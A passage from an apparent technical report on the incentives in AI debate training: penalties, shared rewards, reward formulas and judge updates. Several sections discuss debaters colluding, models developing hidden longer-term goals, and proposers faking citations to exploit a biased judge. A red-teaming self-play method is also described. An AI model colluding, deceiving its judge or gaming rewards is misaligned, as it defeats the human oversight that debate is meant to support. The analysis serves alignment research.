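and its opponent receives the same amount. Here η is the coefficient, μ is the reference policy, and a is the action taken. The average of this payment over the player's possible actions is η times the KL divergence at that point.

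Perolat and colleagues wanted learning to converge. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their options, a common family of learning methods cycles around the equilibrium. They proved that with the credited penalty, play converges to the equilibrium of the altered game, which is unique for every positive η. A larger η speeds up convergence but can move this equilibrium further from the original game's.

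The guaranteed speed also depends on the probability that the opponent's moves lead to the least likely situation. In a debate, a situation might arise only after one particular 200-word speech, so this probability is tiny and the guarantee means little in practice.

Perolat and colleagues proposed another version, in which each player receives only its own penalty, but the penalty at each point is divided by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance lead there. Each player's expected penalty then depends only on its own policy, so the game is again strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game.

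In the first L and R example, B's penalty after R would be divided by the probability that A opens with R. B would have little reason to depart from its reference policy after an opening that A rarely uses. In equilibrium, A opens with R 54% of the time and B gives the refutation 69% of the time. A wins 31% of debates, close to the 30% it can secure in the original game, but the debaters play quite differently than they would in that game. The division is also awkward when a trainer must estimate everything from samples, which is why Perolat and colleagues considered the credited version better suited to zero-sum games.

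They recover the original equilibrium by solving the altered game, making its solution the new reference policy, and repeating. They proved that this converges to an equilibrium of the original game if all of that game's equilibria give every action some probability. In Leduc poker, they instead gradually reduced η from 1 to 0.05, which brought the players' combined gain from best replies down to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier deep-learning method. With lower final values of η, training could diverge.

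Language-model trainers sometimes use moving reference policies too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the trained model's own weights. Together with a better estimate of the divergence, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. In a debate, a moving reference would let the debaters drift further from their starting model over time, which developers often use the penalty to prevent.

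Chen and colleagues apply the credited penalty to Markov games, in which both players act simultaneously in each of a series of states. They work backwards from the last step, and the penalties give each step a unique equilibrium, which rules out the multiple equilibria of the topic example. They also prove that when two learners repeatedly adjust to each other at each step, their latest policies converge, so averaging over saved versions is unnecessary.

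However, they describe the second player as maximizing only its own reward minus its own penalty. This is correct for a single step, but over several steps the second player also gains by leading the first player into situations where the first player incurs a larger penalty.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem on how much data their exact method needs also has a condition that rules out ordinary reference policies. Rearranged, the condition requires every action the reference policy uses to have a probability of at least 0.78, which is impossible if the policy ever randomizes between actions.

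### How far play can move from the original game

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, bound the exploitability of the credited-penalty equilibrium in the original game by

α · T · |log ε|,

where α is the penalty coefficient (β in the examples above), T is the total number of moves, and ε is the lowest probability that the reference policy gives to any action. The divergence at a single move is at most |log ε|, so no strategy can incur a total penalty above this amount. The bound shrinks to zero as α does, so a small enough penalty leaves play close to an equilibrium of the original game.

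For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a move. Suppose a debate has six speeches of 200 tokens, so T is 1,200, and the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens. The least likely token has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, which makes |log ε| at least 11.5. With α = 0.1, the bound is at least 1,380, although no debater can gain more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.05, α would have to be below 0.000004.

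By comparison, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested coefficients from 0.05 to 1 when training language models on mathematics problems (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025). Treating a whole speech as one move doesn't help, because T falls to 6 but the log-probability of the least likely speech is 200 times as large.

A more informative limit applies to individual arguments. Suppose the one-speech game is at equilibrium and a debater's reference policy produces a certain speech with probability p. Always giving that speech incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). At equilibrium the debater cannot gain overall by switching to it, so switching can raise its chance of winning by at most this amount. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.46 for a speech with p = 0.01, and it reaches 1 when p is about 1 in 22,000. A debater therefore has little to gain by switching to arguments that the reference policy would readily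 produce, but it might leave a decisive, obscure refutation unused.

The own-penalty game also limits a debater's total departure from its reference policy. A debater can always follow its reference policy and incur no penalty, and a win is worth at most 1, so a best reply never has an expected penalty above 1. With β = 0.1, its total divergence is therefore at most 10, which averages less than 0.017 per token over three speeches of 200 tokens each. If β stays the same, longer speeches lower this per-token limit.

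Reducing the penalty during training is another way to approach the original game. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, rewarded both players for randomizing, which is equivalent to a credited KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They proved that if the weight on this term shrinks at the right rate, simple gradient updates converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The error falls with the cube root of the number of updates, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many updates. The proof covers policies stored as tables, with an entry for every action in every state, but not neural networks.

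### Penalties in the reward, in the loss and in the training method

A trainer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, which training minimizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the trainer gives the reward score at the end of the output and spreads the penalty over the tokens.

Zhang and Ba show that putting the KL penalty in the reward rather than the loss changes what the model learns. A penalty in the reward discourages each token in proportion to the total divergence from that token to the end of the output. A token-level penalty in the loss counts only the divergence at that token. They recommend putting the penalty in the loss for long chains of reasoning, even though putting it in the reward matches the stated objective better.

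When the loss includes a token-level penalty, A chooses its opening based on the expected verdict and the opening's own divergence. Penalties later in the debate do not affect that choice. In the topic example, the debaters would therefore have no reason to coordinate, and only the even split would remain.

Crediting A with B's penalty would also add nothing to A's update if the debaters have separate parameters, because changing A's parameters cannot change B's divergence at any given point in the transcript. A trainer who wants the credited-penalty game has to put B's penalty into A's reward and give A's opening credit for what B says afterwards.

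How the trainer estimates the divergence also matters. Shah and colleagues compared two estimates that are both correct on average. K1 is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities of the sampled token, and K3 adds a correction that reduces noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that only using K1 in the reward pushed the policy in the right direction on average.

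| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | correct updates, stable training | no penalty on average, unstable training |
| K3 | biased updates, training collapsed | biased updates, stable training |

Differentiating K1 in the loss gives an update that averages to zero, so a developer could report a KL penalty while the debaters played the unpenalized game with extra noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports an experiment with an incorrect estimate of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At every coefficient, the model that used it drifted further from the reference policy to reach the same reward.

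K3 in the loss, which the popular training method GRPO uses, penalizes the divergence of the reference policy from the trained policy instead of the reverse. When each debater speaks once, this divergence still depends only on the debater's own policy, so the own-penalty game remains strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game. But the equilibrium changes, and in the L and R example B would give its refutation 90% of the time instead of 99.55%.

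Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), limit divergence without an explicit penalty. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other, using a loss derived from the same objective, reward minus β times the divergence. If a trainer ranks A's possible speeches at some point in the debate by their expected verdicts, and the rankings fit DPO's assumptions about preferences, A's policy at that point moves towards π_ref(a) · exp[v(a)/β]. Penalties for later speeches, by either debater, affect the result only if the trainer includes them in the ranking.

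In best-of-N sampling, a debater draws N speeches from the reference policy and gives the one that scores best. No speech becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the divergence is at most log N. This method subtracts no penalty from the payoffs, so they remain v and 1 − v, and the game is constant-sum with fewer strategies available. In the L and R example, B would find its refutation only 15% of the time by drawing 16 replies, and A would do best to open with R. B would have to draw about 540 replies to give the refutation as often as it does with a penalty of β = 0.1.

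### Length and format penalties

The same algebra applies to other penalties on a debater's own text, such as 0.001 per word. The debaters remain rivals under such a penalty if each speaks once. Over several turns this can again fail, because one debater's opening can force the other to write more.

Suppose A has a 0.35 chance of winning with a sober opening, and neither debater writes anything extra. If A instead opens with a long list of weak claims, B can write a 200-word rebuttal and win with probability 0.8, or reply briefly and win with probability 0.5. The rebuttal carries a penalty of 0.2, but B still prefers it because its net payoff is 0.6. If each debater is penalized only for its own words, A prefers the sober opening, which gives it 0.35 rather than 0.2. If B's penalty is also added to A's payoff, the list gives A 0.4, so A prefers the list.

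Doubling the penalty to 0.002 per word raises the total penalty for the rebuttal to 0.4, so B gives the brief reply instead. A then wins half its debates with the list of weak claims, whether or not it receives a credit. A length penalty can therefore reward claims that take longer to refute than to make.

A hard word limit doesn't have this side effect. It removes some strategies and leaves the payoffs v and 1 − v unchanged, although it can prevent a debater from giving a full rebuttal.

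A fine for breaking a format rule, such as a requirement to mark quotations, is harmless if a debater can always comply without hurting its chances. A best reply then never incurs the fine, whatever the opponent does. If complying sometimes uses up words or makes an argument less persuasive, an opponent may be able to create those situations, as with length. If a debater who breaks the format instead forfeits the debate, the payoffs stay constant-sum because the opponent wins. The rules then also need a way to pick a winner when both debaters break the format.

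### A debate experiment with smoothed best replies

A KL penalty smooths a debater's best reply, so the debater mostly gives its strongest argument but keeps some probability on the others. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* studies a related kind of smoothing, in which random noise changes the payoffs before a player picks the best option. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the player's choice probabilities are exactly those of a KL-penalized best reply with a uniform reference policy.

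*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* gives a theoretical reason for adding noise. Suppose a player can ask an oracle for the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. If the oracle is exact, the regret of an efficient algorithm can grow with √N, where N is the number of possible statements, which is enormous for text. With noise, regret over T debates grows only with √(T · ln N).

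The paper then tested smoothing on 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of the QuALITY dataset. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and the evidence they selected. GPT-3.5 played all three roles. A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge rated how likely each answer was to be correct, then either continued the debate or voted.

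In the control condition, all three models always chose their most likely next token. The experiment compared this with three kinds of smoothing:

- Reward noise: each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Sampling: the debaters chose their words at random from the model's distribution, at a temperature of 0.8.
- Combined: the debaters used both.

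The judge picked the correct answer more often in all three conditions than in the control. The improvement was largest in the combined condition (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test), where the judge also gave an answer more often (p = 0.035). The judge's probabilities often stayed close to 50% in the control condition, but favoured the correct answer more clearly in most rounds in the combined condition.

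This is weak evidence that smoothing helps. With three conditions compared against one control, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, and neither result meets that threshold. The experiment also did not test whether a KL penalty during training leads to better debates, because it involved no training. The noise changed only the numbers in the debaters' prompts and the way they chose words.

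## Shared rewards and verdicts that both debaters can win or lose

Besides adding KL and length penalties, developers may want to reward qualities of the debate itself, such as clarity or agreement on a correct answer. Whether this weakens the debaters' rivalry depends on whose behaviour determines the reward.

Suppose a trainer scores each debater's speech for helpfulness and adds λ times that score to the debater's reward. If each debater speaks once, without hearing the other, its score depends only on its own strategy, so the two remain rivals, as they do with a KL penalty. A debater may give up some chance of winning to be more helpful, but it has no reason to help its opponent. Over several turns, one debater may be able to push the other into less helpful replies, which causes the same problem as a length penalty.

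With a shared reward, both debaters receive the same amount, λh(x, y). If h is simply the sum of two separate scores, a(x) + b(y), then A's payoff is

v + λ·a(x) + λ·b(y),

and the last term doesn't affect A's best replies. Paying both debaters for their total helpfulness therefore gives them the same best replies as paying each for its own. The trouble starts when h depends on the combination of strategies, as with a bonus that the debaters get only if neither attacks the other.

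### When both debaters gain by holding back

Suppose each debater can either challenge its opponent's argument or accommodate it. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one challenges, that debater wins with probability 0.8. If both accommodate, each also receives a reward of λ.

| | B challenges | B accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
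| A accommodates | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 + λ, 0.5 + λ |

Mutual challenge is an equilibrium for every λ, because if only one debater stops challenging, that debater's reward drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If both accommodate, each gets 0.5 + λ, and a debater who switches to challenging gets 0.8 instead. Mutual accommodation is therefore also an equilibrium when λ is at least 0.3. At λ = 0.3, it gives each debater 0.8, compared with 0.5 for mutual challenge.

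When λ is below 0.3, challenging is better whatever the opponent does, just as it is without the shared reward, although the game fails Heyman and Gupta's table check for every positive λ. The debaters are in a prisoner's dilemma. With λ = 0.2, both would prefer mutual accommodation, which gives each 0.7, but each does better individually by challenging.

When λ is 0.3 or more, equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable. If A plays its strategy from the mutual-challenge equilibrium and B plays its strategy from the mutual-accommodation equilibrium, the result is not an equilibrium, because B gets 0.2 and would do better by challenging too.

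The reason is easiest to see from the proof for constant-sum games. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, and let u be A's payoff. Since x is A's best reply to y,

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y).

Since y′ is B's best reply to x′, and B gains whatever A loses,

u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

So A does at least as well in the first equilibrium as in the second. Swapping the equilibria in the same argument shows the reverse, so all these payoffs are equal and x′ is also a best reply to y. With a shared reward, B's best reply no longer has to be the one that hurts A most. For example, when A accommodates at λ = 0.4, B's best reply is to accommodate too, which gives A 0.9, although B could hold A to 0.2 by challenging.

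The result of training can then depend on where the debaters start. With λ = 0.4, accommodating gets more reward than challenging only if the opponent accommodates more than 75% of the time. Debaters that gradually shift towards whichever gets more reward will end up always accommodating if both start by accommodating 80% of the time, and always challenging if both start at 70%. A model that earlier training has made agreeable might start above the threshold. Each debater wins half its debates in either equilibrium, so a developer could not tell from the win rates which one training had reached.

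This example also shows that the R₁ + R₂ bound on the damage from extra payoff terms can be exact. Each debater's shared reward has a range of λ, so at λ = 0.3 the bound is 0.6. If both accommodate, each could gain 0.3 in win probability by challenging, for a combined gain of 0.6.

### Turning the judge's confidence into a reward

A game can also stop being constant-sum without any bonus. Many judges report a confidence p that A is right instead of just naming a winner, and the trainer has to convert p into two rewards. Three formulas behave differently:

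| Rewards for A and B | Sum | Judge is certain to end at p = 0.5 | Even chance of p = 0.1 or p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and 1 − p | 1 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| log[p/(1 − p)] and log[(1 − p)/p] | 0 | 0 each | 0 each |
| log p and log(1 − p) | varies | −0.69 each | −1.20 each |

With log rewards, a debater loses more when the judge's confidence in its side falls from 0.5 to 0.1 than it gains when that confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Both debaters therefore prefer an undecided judge to a gamble on a decisive one.

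Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.5 and either debater can ask it to check a quotation. Neither debater knows what the check will show, but it will move the judge's confidence to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. If that confidence is well calibrated, the check would raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Neither debater will ask for it under the log reward, and both are indifferent under the other two formulas. A debater who already knew that the quotation supported its side would ask for the check under any of the three, so the problem arises only with evidence the debaters are unsure about.

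The log-odds formula keeps the debaters' interests opposed but changes the game by making a debater willing to take large risks for near-certainty. For example, a debater would give up a sure confidence of 0.8, which scores 1.39, for an even chance of 0.99 or 0.2, which scores 1.60 on average, even though the average confidence falls to about 0.6.

*Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates* presents an economic model in which two debaters address an audience in turn. If their preferences are zero-sum or risk-neutral, the debate reveals the truth when the second speaker can only add information, and nothing when the second speaker can obscure what the first showed. A debater rewarded with p is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average confidence. Log-odds rewards are zero-sum but not risk-neutral, and log rewards are neither.

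Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared the three formulas while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate. They used a version of DPO in which the model learns how strongly to prefer one speech over another for the same side. If C₀ and C₁ are the judge's estimated confidence in that side after each speech, and r is the reward formula, the target probability of preferring the first speech is

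σ(γ·r(C₀) − γ·r(C₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how sharply the model should distinguish the speeches. With γ = 1, the targets for two pairs of speeches are as follows.

| Formula | Confidence of 0.8 against 0.7 | Confidence of 0.2 against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Log confidence | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds | 0.63 | 0.69 |

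The log formula therefore puts most of its emphasis on speeches by a debater who is losing. To compare the formulas fairly, Arnesen and colleagues chose a γ for each one so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight. They then ran one round of training with each formula.

The models trained on log-odds and on log confidence won 76% and 79% of debates against the model from before this round. Against a model trained with ordinary DPO, they won 71% and 67%. But they won only 42% and 41% against the model trained directly on confidence, so Arnesen and colleagues used the direct confidence formula for their main experiments.

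This comparison measured how successful the models were at winning debates, so it doesn't show whether the log reward made them avoid decisive evidence. The training method would also have weakened any such effect, because for an opening speech the trainer averaged the judge's confidence over two continuations of the debate before taking the logarithm. Confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore scored log 0.5, the same as two confidences of 0.5. A closing speech had only one transcript to score, so some risk aversion could remain there.

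### Draws

If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, a draw keeps the game constant-sum only if it pays each debater ½. Let w be A's probability of winning, t the probability of a draw and d the payoff that each debater gets from a draw. A's expected payoff is

w + d·t = (w + t/2) + (d − ½)·t.

B's payoff splits in the same way, and the two bracketed amounts sum to 1. Giving each debater d for a draw is therefore the same as giving each ½ plus a shared reward of d − ½. In the earlier example, if mutual accommodation always led to a draw, it would become an equilibrium when a draw gave each debater 0.8.

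When a draw gives each debater a reward below ½, both want to avoid inconclusive debates, which can also discourage criticism. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post by Abram Demski, quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

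Suppose the debater would win half the time if it didn't point out the flaw. If it does point it out, the judge is confused 10% of the time, and the debater wins 55% of the other debates. If confusion leads to a draw worth ½, the expected reward for pointing out the flaw is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the debater does it. If both debaters get nothing when the judge is confused, the expected reward is only 0.495, so the debater keeps quiet. Kovarik concluded that debate needs fully opposed rewards.

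### Critics who can agree

Opposed rewards in proposer-critic debate force the critic to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones, because it can win only if the judge rejects the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree with the proposer. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct, so both debaters can win or both can lose.

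One way to turn this into rewards is to pay each debater 1 if the judge's verdict matches its position and 0 otherwise. The payoffs sum to 1 if the debaters disagree, and to 2 or 0 if they agree. Suppose the judge accepts a flawed answer 80% of the time if the critic agrees with it and 40% of the time if the critic objects. For a correct answer, the figures are 90% and 60%. The critic's expected payoffs are then:

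| | Critic agrees | Critic disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, both can win | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Correct answer, critic wins only if the judge rejects it | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flawed answer, both can win | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Flawed answer, critic wins only if the judge rejects it | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The joint-win rule stops the critic from attacking the correct answer, but also makes it endorse the flawed one. Under this rule, the critic agrees whenever the judge's two acceptance probabilities add up to more than 1. The rule therefore works well only if the judge is hard to convince of a wrong answer that both debaters support.

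Lowering the reward for agreement can help. Suppose that when the debaters disagree, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. When they agree, both get 0 if the judge accepts the answer and −1 if the judge rejects it. The critic then expects 0.2 from objecting to the flawed answer and −0.2 from agreeing with it. For the correct answer, it expects −0.2 from objecting and −0.1 from agreeing. The critic therefore objects to the flawed answer and agrees with the correct one, though the game is still general-sum. But if the judge accepted the flawed answer 95% of the time with the critic's support and 60% of the time without it, the critic would agree with the flawed answer again.

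Elasky and colleagues did not train any debaters, so their experiments don't show how critics would respond to such incentives. They tested whether an existing model's critique helps a weaker model judge answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference on the other two. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. On those three pairs, most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The judge's rate of accepting them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers stayed about the same.

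On the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and took the critic's objections on trust instead of verifying them. If judges defer just as much when the critic agrees, training with a joint-win reward would encourage critics to endorse whatever the proposer says.

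### Paying debaters to concede

Unlike Kovarik, Demski argued for general-sum payoffs. A debater who is losing a zero-sum debate has nothing to lose by making dishonest counterarguments, and may get the last word. To discourage this, Demski proposed scoring every turn. A debater gets 1 point if the judge thinks it has decisively refuted the previous argument, and 0 if it concedes or fails to convince the judge. It loses 2 points if its opponent refutes its argument.

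The extra point of punishment matters if a debate can end at any time. Let e be the probability that it ends after a given turn, and suppose that the opponent will expose a dishonest refutation if the debate continues. With a loss of only 1 point, the dishonest refutation is worth

1 − (1 − e) = e,

which is always more than the 0 points for conceding. With a loss of 2 points, it is worth

1 − 2(1 − e) = 2e − 1,

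which is negative if the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

However, the same punishment discourages honest refutations when the judge is easy to mislead. If an honest refutation has a 60% chance of losing to a dishonest reply, it is worth 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the debater would rather concede and leave the lie unrefuted. If the loss were 1 point instead of 2, the refutation would be worth 0.4 points and the debater would make it. Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was a serious problem and that the post gave little reason to prefer general-sum scoring.

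Demski also argued that general-sum debate would let a trainer penalize both debaters for lying, if a tool could detect lies inside a model. In a debate where one side must defend a false answer, such a penalty would stop that side from playing. But the rules proposed by Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, so a trainer could use the tool there while keeping the debate constant-sum.

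### Whether opposition helps debaters learn

Debaters have to learn which arguments the judge accepts before they can play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and finds that opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperative ones. In its model, a proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions and a responder tries to refute each answer. Both see the judge's verdicts but never the correct answers, and the aim is for the proposer to make few mistakes.

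They first proved a result in favour of opposition. Call a round irrefutable if the proposer gives the correct answer with arguments that win whatever the responder does. Let U be the number of irrefutable rounds out of T. The proposer can make mistakes only in the other T − U rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, so if the proposer loses P rounds and the responder loses R,

mistakes ≤ T − U = P + (R − U).

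A perfect proposer would never lose, so P is the proposer's regret. A perfect responder would lose only the irrefutable rounds, so R − U is the responder's regret. If both learn to play well, the proposer makes few mistakes. The proof relies on the game being constant-sum when it assumes that every round has exactly one loser.

One of their examples shows what happens without an effective opponent. The proposer answers the same question repeatedly and can support its answer with one of two arguments. One is a real proof, which makes the judge give the correct verdict. If the proposer uses the other, the judge agrees with whatever the responder says. A responder who always supports the proposer lets it win with a wrong answer and a worthless argument. The proposer starts with that combination one time in four and then has no reason to change, so it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds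 on average. A responder who always objects forces the proposer to find the real proof, after at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Their example in favour of cooperation has one question whose correct answer the judge always reveals in its verdict. The answer to every other question is no, but the proposer must guess a new secret bit each time to defend it, so a strong responder can defeat that answer half the time. Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake in total, because after one verdict they know the answer to the revealing question. Opposed debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time when the revealing question comes up in every round.

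This happens because regret on the other questions is so high that a proposer could guess randomly on the revealing question forever without worsening its worst case. But it would needlessly lose half its debates. If it instead repeated the answer the judge had just given, it would win every later round and have an equally good worst-case guarantee. The example shows that this guarantee is too weak to ensure learning, but not that opposed debaters lack a reason to learn.

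The cooperative debaters in this theory also share the goal of answering correctly. A trainer can't reward that goal directly, because the correct answers are unknown. A shared reward based on the judge's verdicts would give both debaters a reason to exploit the judge's errors.

Such errors can badly hurt even debaters who want to answer correctly. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, all questions have the same answer, and the judge gives it for three out of four combinations of arguments. Cooperative debaters can learn the answer by trying random arguments and following the majority of verdicts, with fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, its verdicts are correct only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time, so the debaters learn nothing and are wrong half the time.

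### Collusion and short-sighted training

The main argument against shared rewards is that debaters may collude, for instance by ignoring each other's mistakes. One reply is that this argument treats training as a negotiation between two people. If each update reinforces only what raised a debater's reward in the current debate (myopic training), debaters have no reason to give up a gain now in exchange for cooperation later.

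The accommodate-or-challenge game shows when this reply works. With λ = 0.2, challenging always earns a higher reward in the current debate, so myopic training leads away from mutual accommodation even though both debaters would prefer it. With λ = 0.4, accommodating is a best response to an opponent who accommodates, so myopic training can settle on mutual accommodation without either debater planning ahead or making a deal.

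Longer-term incentives can sustain collusion at smaller values of λ. Suppose that the debaters play this game repeatedly, with a probability δ of another round after each one, and that each accommodates until the other challenges and then challenges forever. Challenging first yields 0.8 once and 0.5 in every later round, whereas continued accommodation yields 0.5 + λ each time. Accommodation is stable if

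δ ≥ 1 − λ/0.3.

With λ = 0.2, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation between the debaters. They could never sustain it with λ = 0, because cooperation would create nothing extra to share. If both know in advance which round is the last, they will challenge in that round, so neither has a reason to accommodate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

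A trainer can easily make training myopic across debates by crediting each speech only with the result of its own debate. Making it myopic within a debate is harder, because an early question may expose a contradiction several turns later, and a trainer who ignored later consequences would stop rewarding that preparation. Demski's turn-by-turn scoring suits myopic training within a debate better than a single final verdict does, because each statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next statement.

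Myopic training also doesn't guarantee that the trained model cares only about the current debate. A model might develop longer-term goals that happen to fit its training rewards, and two copies of it could then have reasons to cooperate that aren't in the payoff table.

### Shared rewards in other language-model games

Some self-play methods outside debate have added terms to a zero-sum game because the original game rewarded useless behaviour. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which responds to them. In the zero-sum version, a separate reward model scores each response. The solver receives this score, and the challenger receives minus the average score of several responses to its instruction.

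In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions with Python code, even when this clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and added this rating, Q, to both players' rewards. They state that this makes the game no longer zero-sum. The average payoffs become

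R + Q for the solver and −R + Q for the challenger,

which sum to 2Q. Since Q depends on both the instruction and the response, it is a shared reward of the kind that can change the players' rivalry. If the two scores always agreed, the challenger's payoff would be 0 whatever it wrote, and it would have no reason to make its instructions harder.

Kuba and colleagues report that training could continue more or less indefinitely with the quality reward. On an instruction-following benchmark, however, the model trained with the quality reward won 40.6% of comparisons against the original model, about the same as the zero-sum version's 40.1%. This comparison used a different reward model from the one that had led the solver to write Python, so it doesn't measure how much the quality reward helps when the zero-sum game goes wrong.

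Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a different kind of reward term in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, an attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to try to get a bad response from a defender. The defender loses if it gives a harmful response, refuses a harmless request or fails to refuse a harmful one, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. Each player also gets a bonus for using the required format, and the attacker gets another for keeping its rewritten request as harmful or harmless as the original.

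Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the game would no longer be zero-sum if these bonuses counted as payoffs. They instead treat the bonuses as a soft way to enforce rules about which strategies each player may use. The game within those rules remains zero-sum, and large enough bonuses would make the players follow the rules almost exactly. They rely on this interpretation because they prove their safety guarantee for the zero-sum game. The guarantee is that in equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt with a response that the reward model scores as safe.

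The attacker moves first and its bonuses depend only on its own output, so subtracting them from the defender's payoff would not change either player's best replies. The defender's format bonus is harmless if the defender can always follow the format without giving a worse response, which is the same condition that applies to a format fine in debate.

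## Frozen, periodically updated and jointly trained judges

The debaters' payoffs, v and 1 − v, depend on the judge that turns a transcript into a verdict. A developer can freeze the judge, update it periodically, or train it at every step alongside the debaters. The payoffs sum to 1 in all three cases, but this guarantees less the more the judge changes.

### A frozen judge

A frozen judge gives the same transcript the same v throughout training, so the debaters play a single constant-sum game and all the earlier results about equilibria and regret apply. This is true whether or not the developer fine-tuned the judge beforehand.

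A judge's bias doesn't change the sum of the payoffs, but it weakens the link between winning and being right, and training can weaken that link further. Suppose that, whatever the critic replies, a judge accepts 70% of correct answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and 80% of wrong answers that come with a fake citation. If the proposer fakes a citation in only one wrong answer out of 100, the judge accepts 30.5% of wrong answers and looks fairly reliable. But faking a citation in a wrong answer is the proposer's best strategy, so a well-trained proposer will do it every time (some debate-training experiments have run into similar problems). In equilibrium, the proposer gets 0.8 and the critic 0.2, and every answer the judge accepts is wrong. Low exploitability here only means that the proposer has found the judge's weak point.

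### A judge updated between rounds

Let v_t be A's probability of winning under the judge that decides debate t. The payoffs v_t and 1 − v_t still sum to 1, so updating the judge produces a sequence of different constant-sum games. Most of the earlier regret proof still works. When we add the debaters' average regrets, A's actual win rate cancels and leaves

total regret = max over x of avg[v_t(x, y_t)] − min over y of avg[v_t(x_t, y)],

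where the averages run over all the debates. With a single judge, the average of v(x, y_t) equals v(x, ȳ), so low regret brings the average strategies close to an equilibrium. With a changing judge, that equality can fail, because B's strategy can change along with the judge.

*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to debate. Debater A leads with evidence or reasoning, and debater B disputes one or the other. For the first half of training, B wins if it disputes whatever A led with. Then the developer updates the judge, and B wins whenever it disputes the evidence. Suppose both debaters choose between their two options with equal probability in the first half. After the update, B always disputes the evidence, while A, whose choice no longer matters, keeps choosing as before. Both play an equilibrium in every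 debate, and neither has any regret.

On average, A leads with evidence half the time and B disputes it 75% of the time. These average strategies are not an equilibrium under the first judge, the second judge, or a judge that averages the two. In each case, the debaters could gain a total of 0.25 by switching to best replies.

A debater can keep its individual regret low under any sequence of judges. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret over T debates grows only about as fast as √T, even if an adversary who has seen all earlier play chooses each new game.

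But a debater can have low regret without having adapted to the current judge. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which a player picks a number, and the equilibrium choice is 1 for the first half of the rounds and −1 for the second. A learner that always plays the best reply to its whole record moves slowly after the switch and has only reached 0 by the last round. Yet its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

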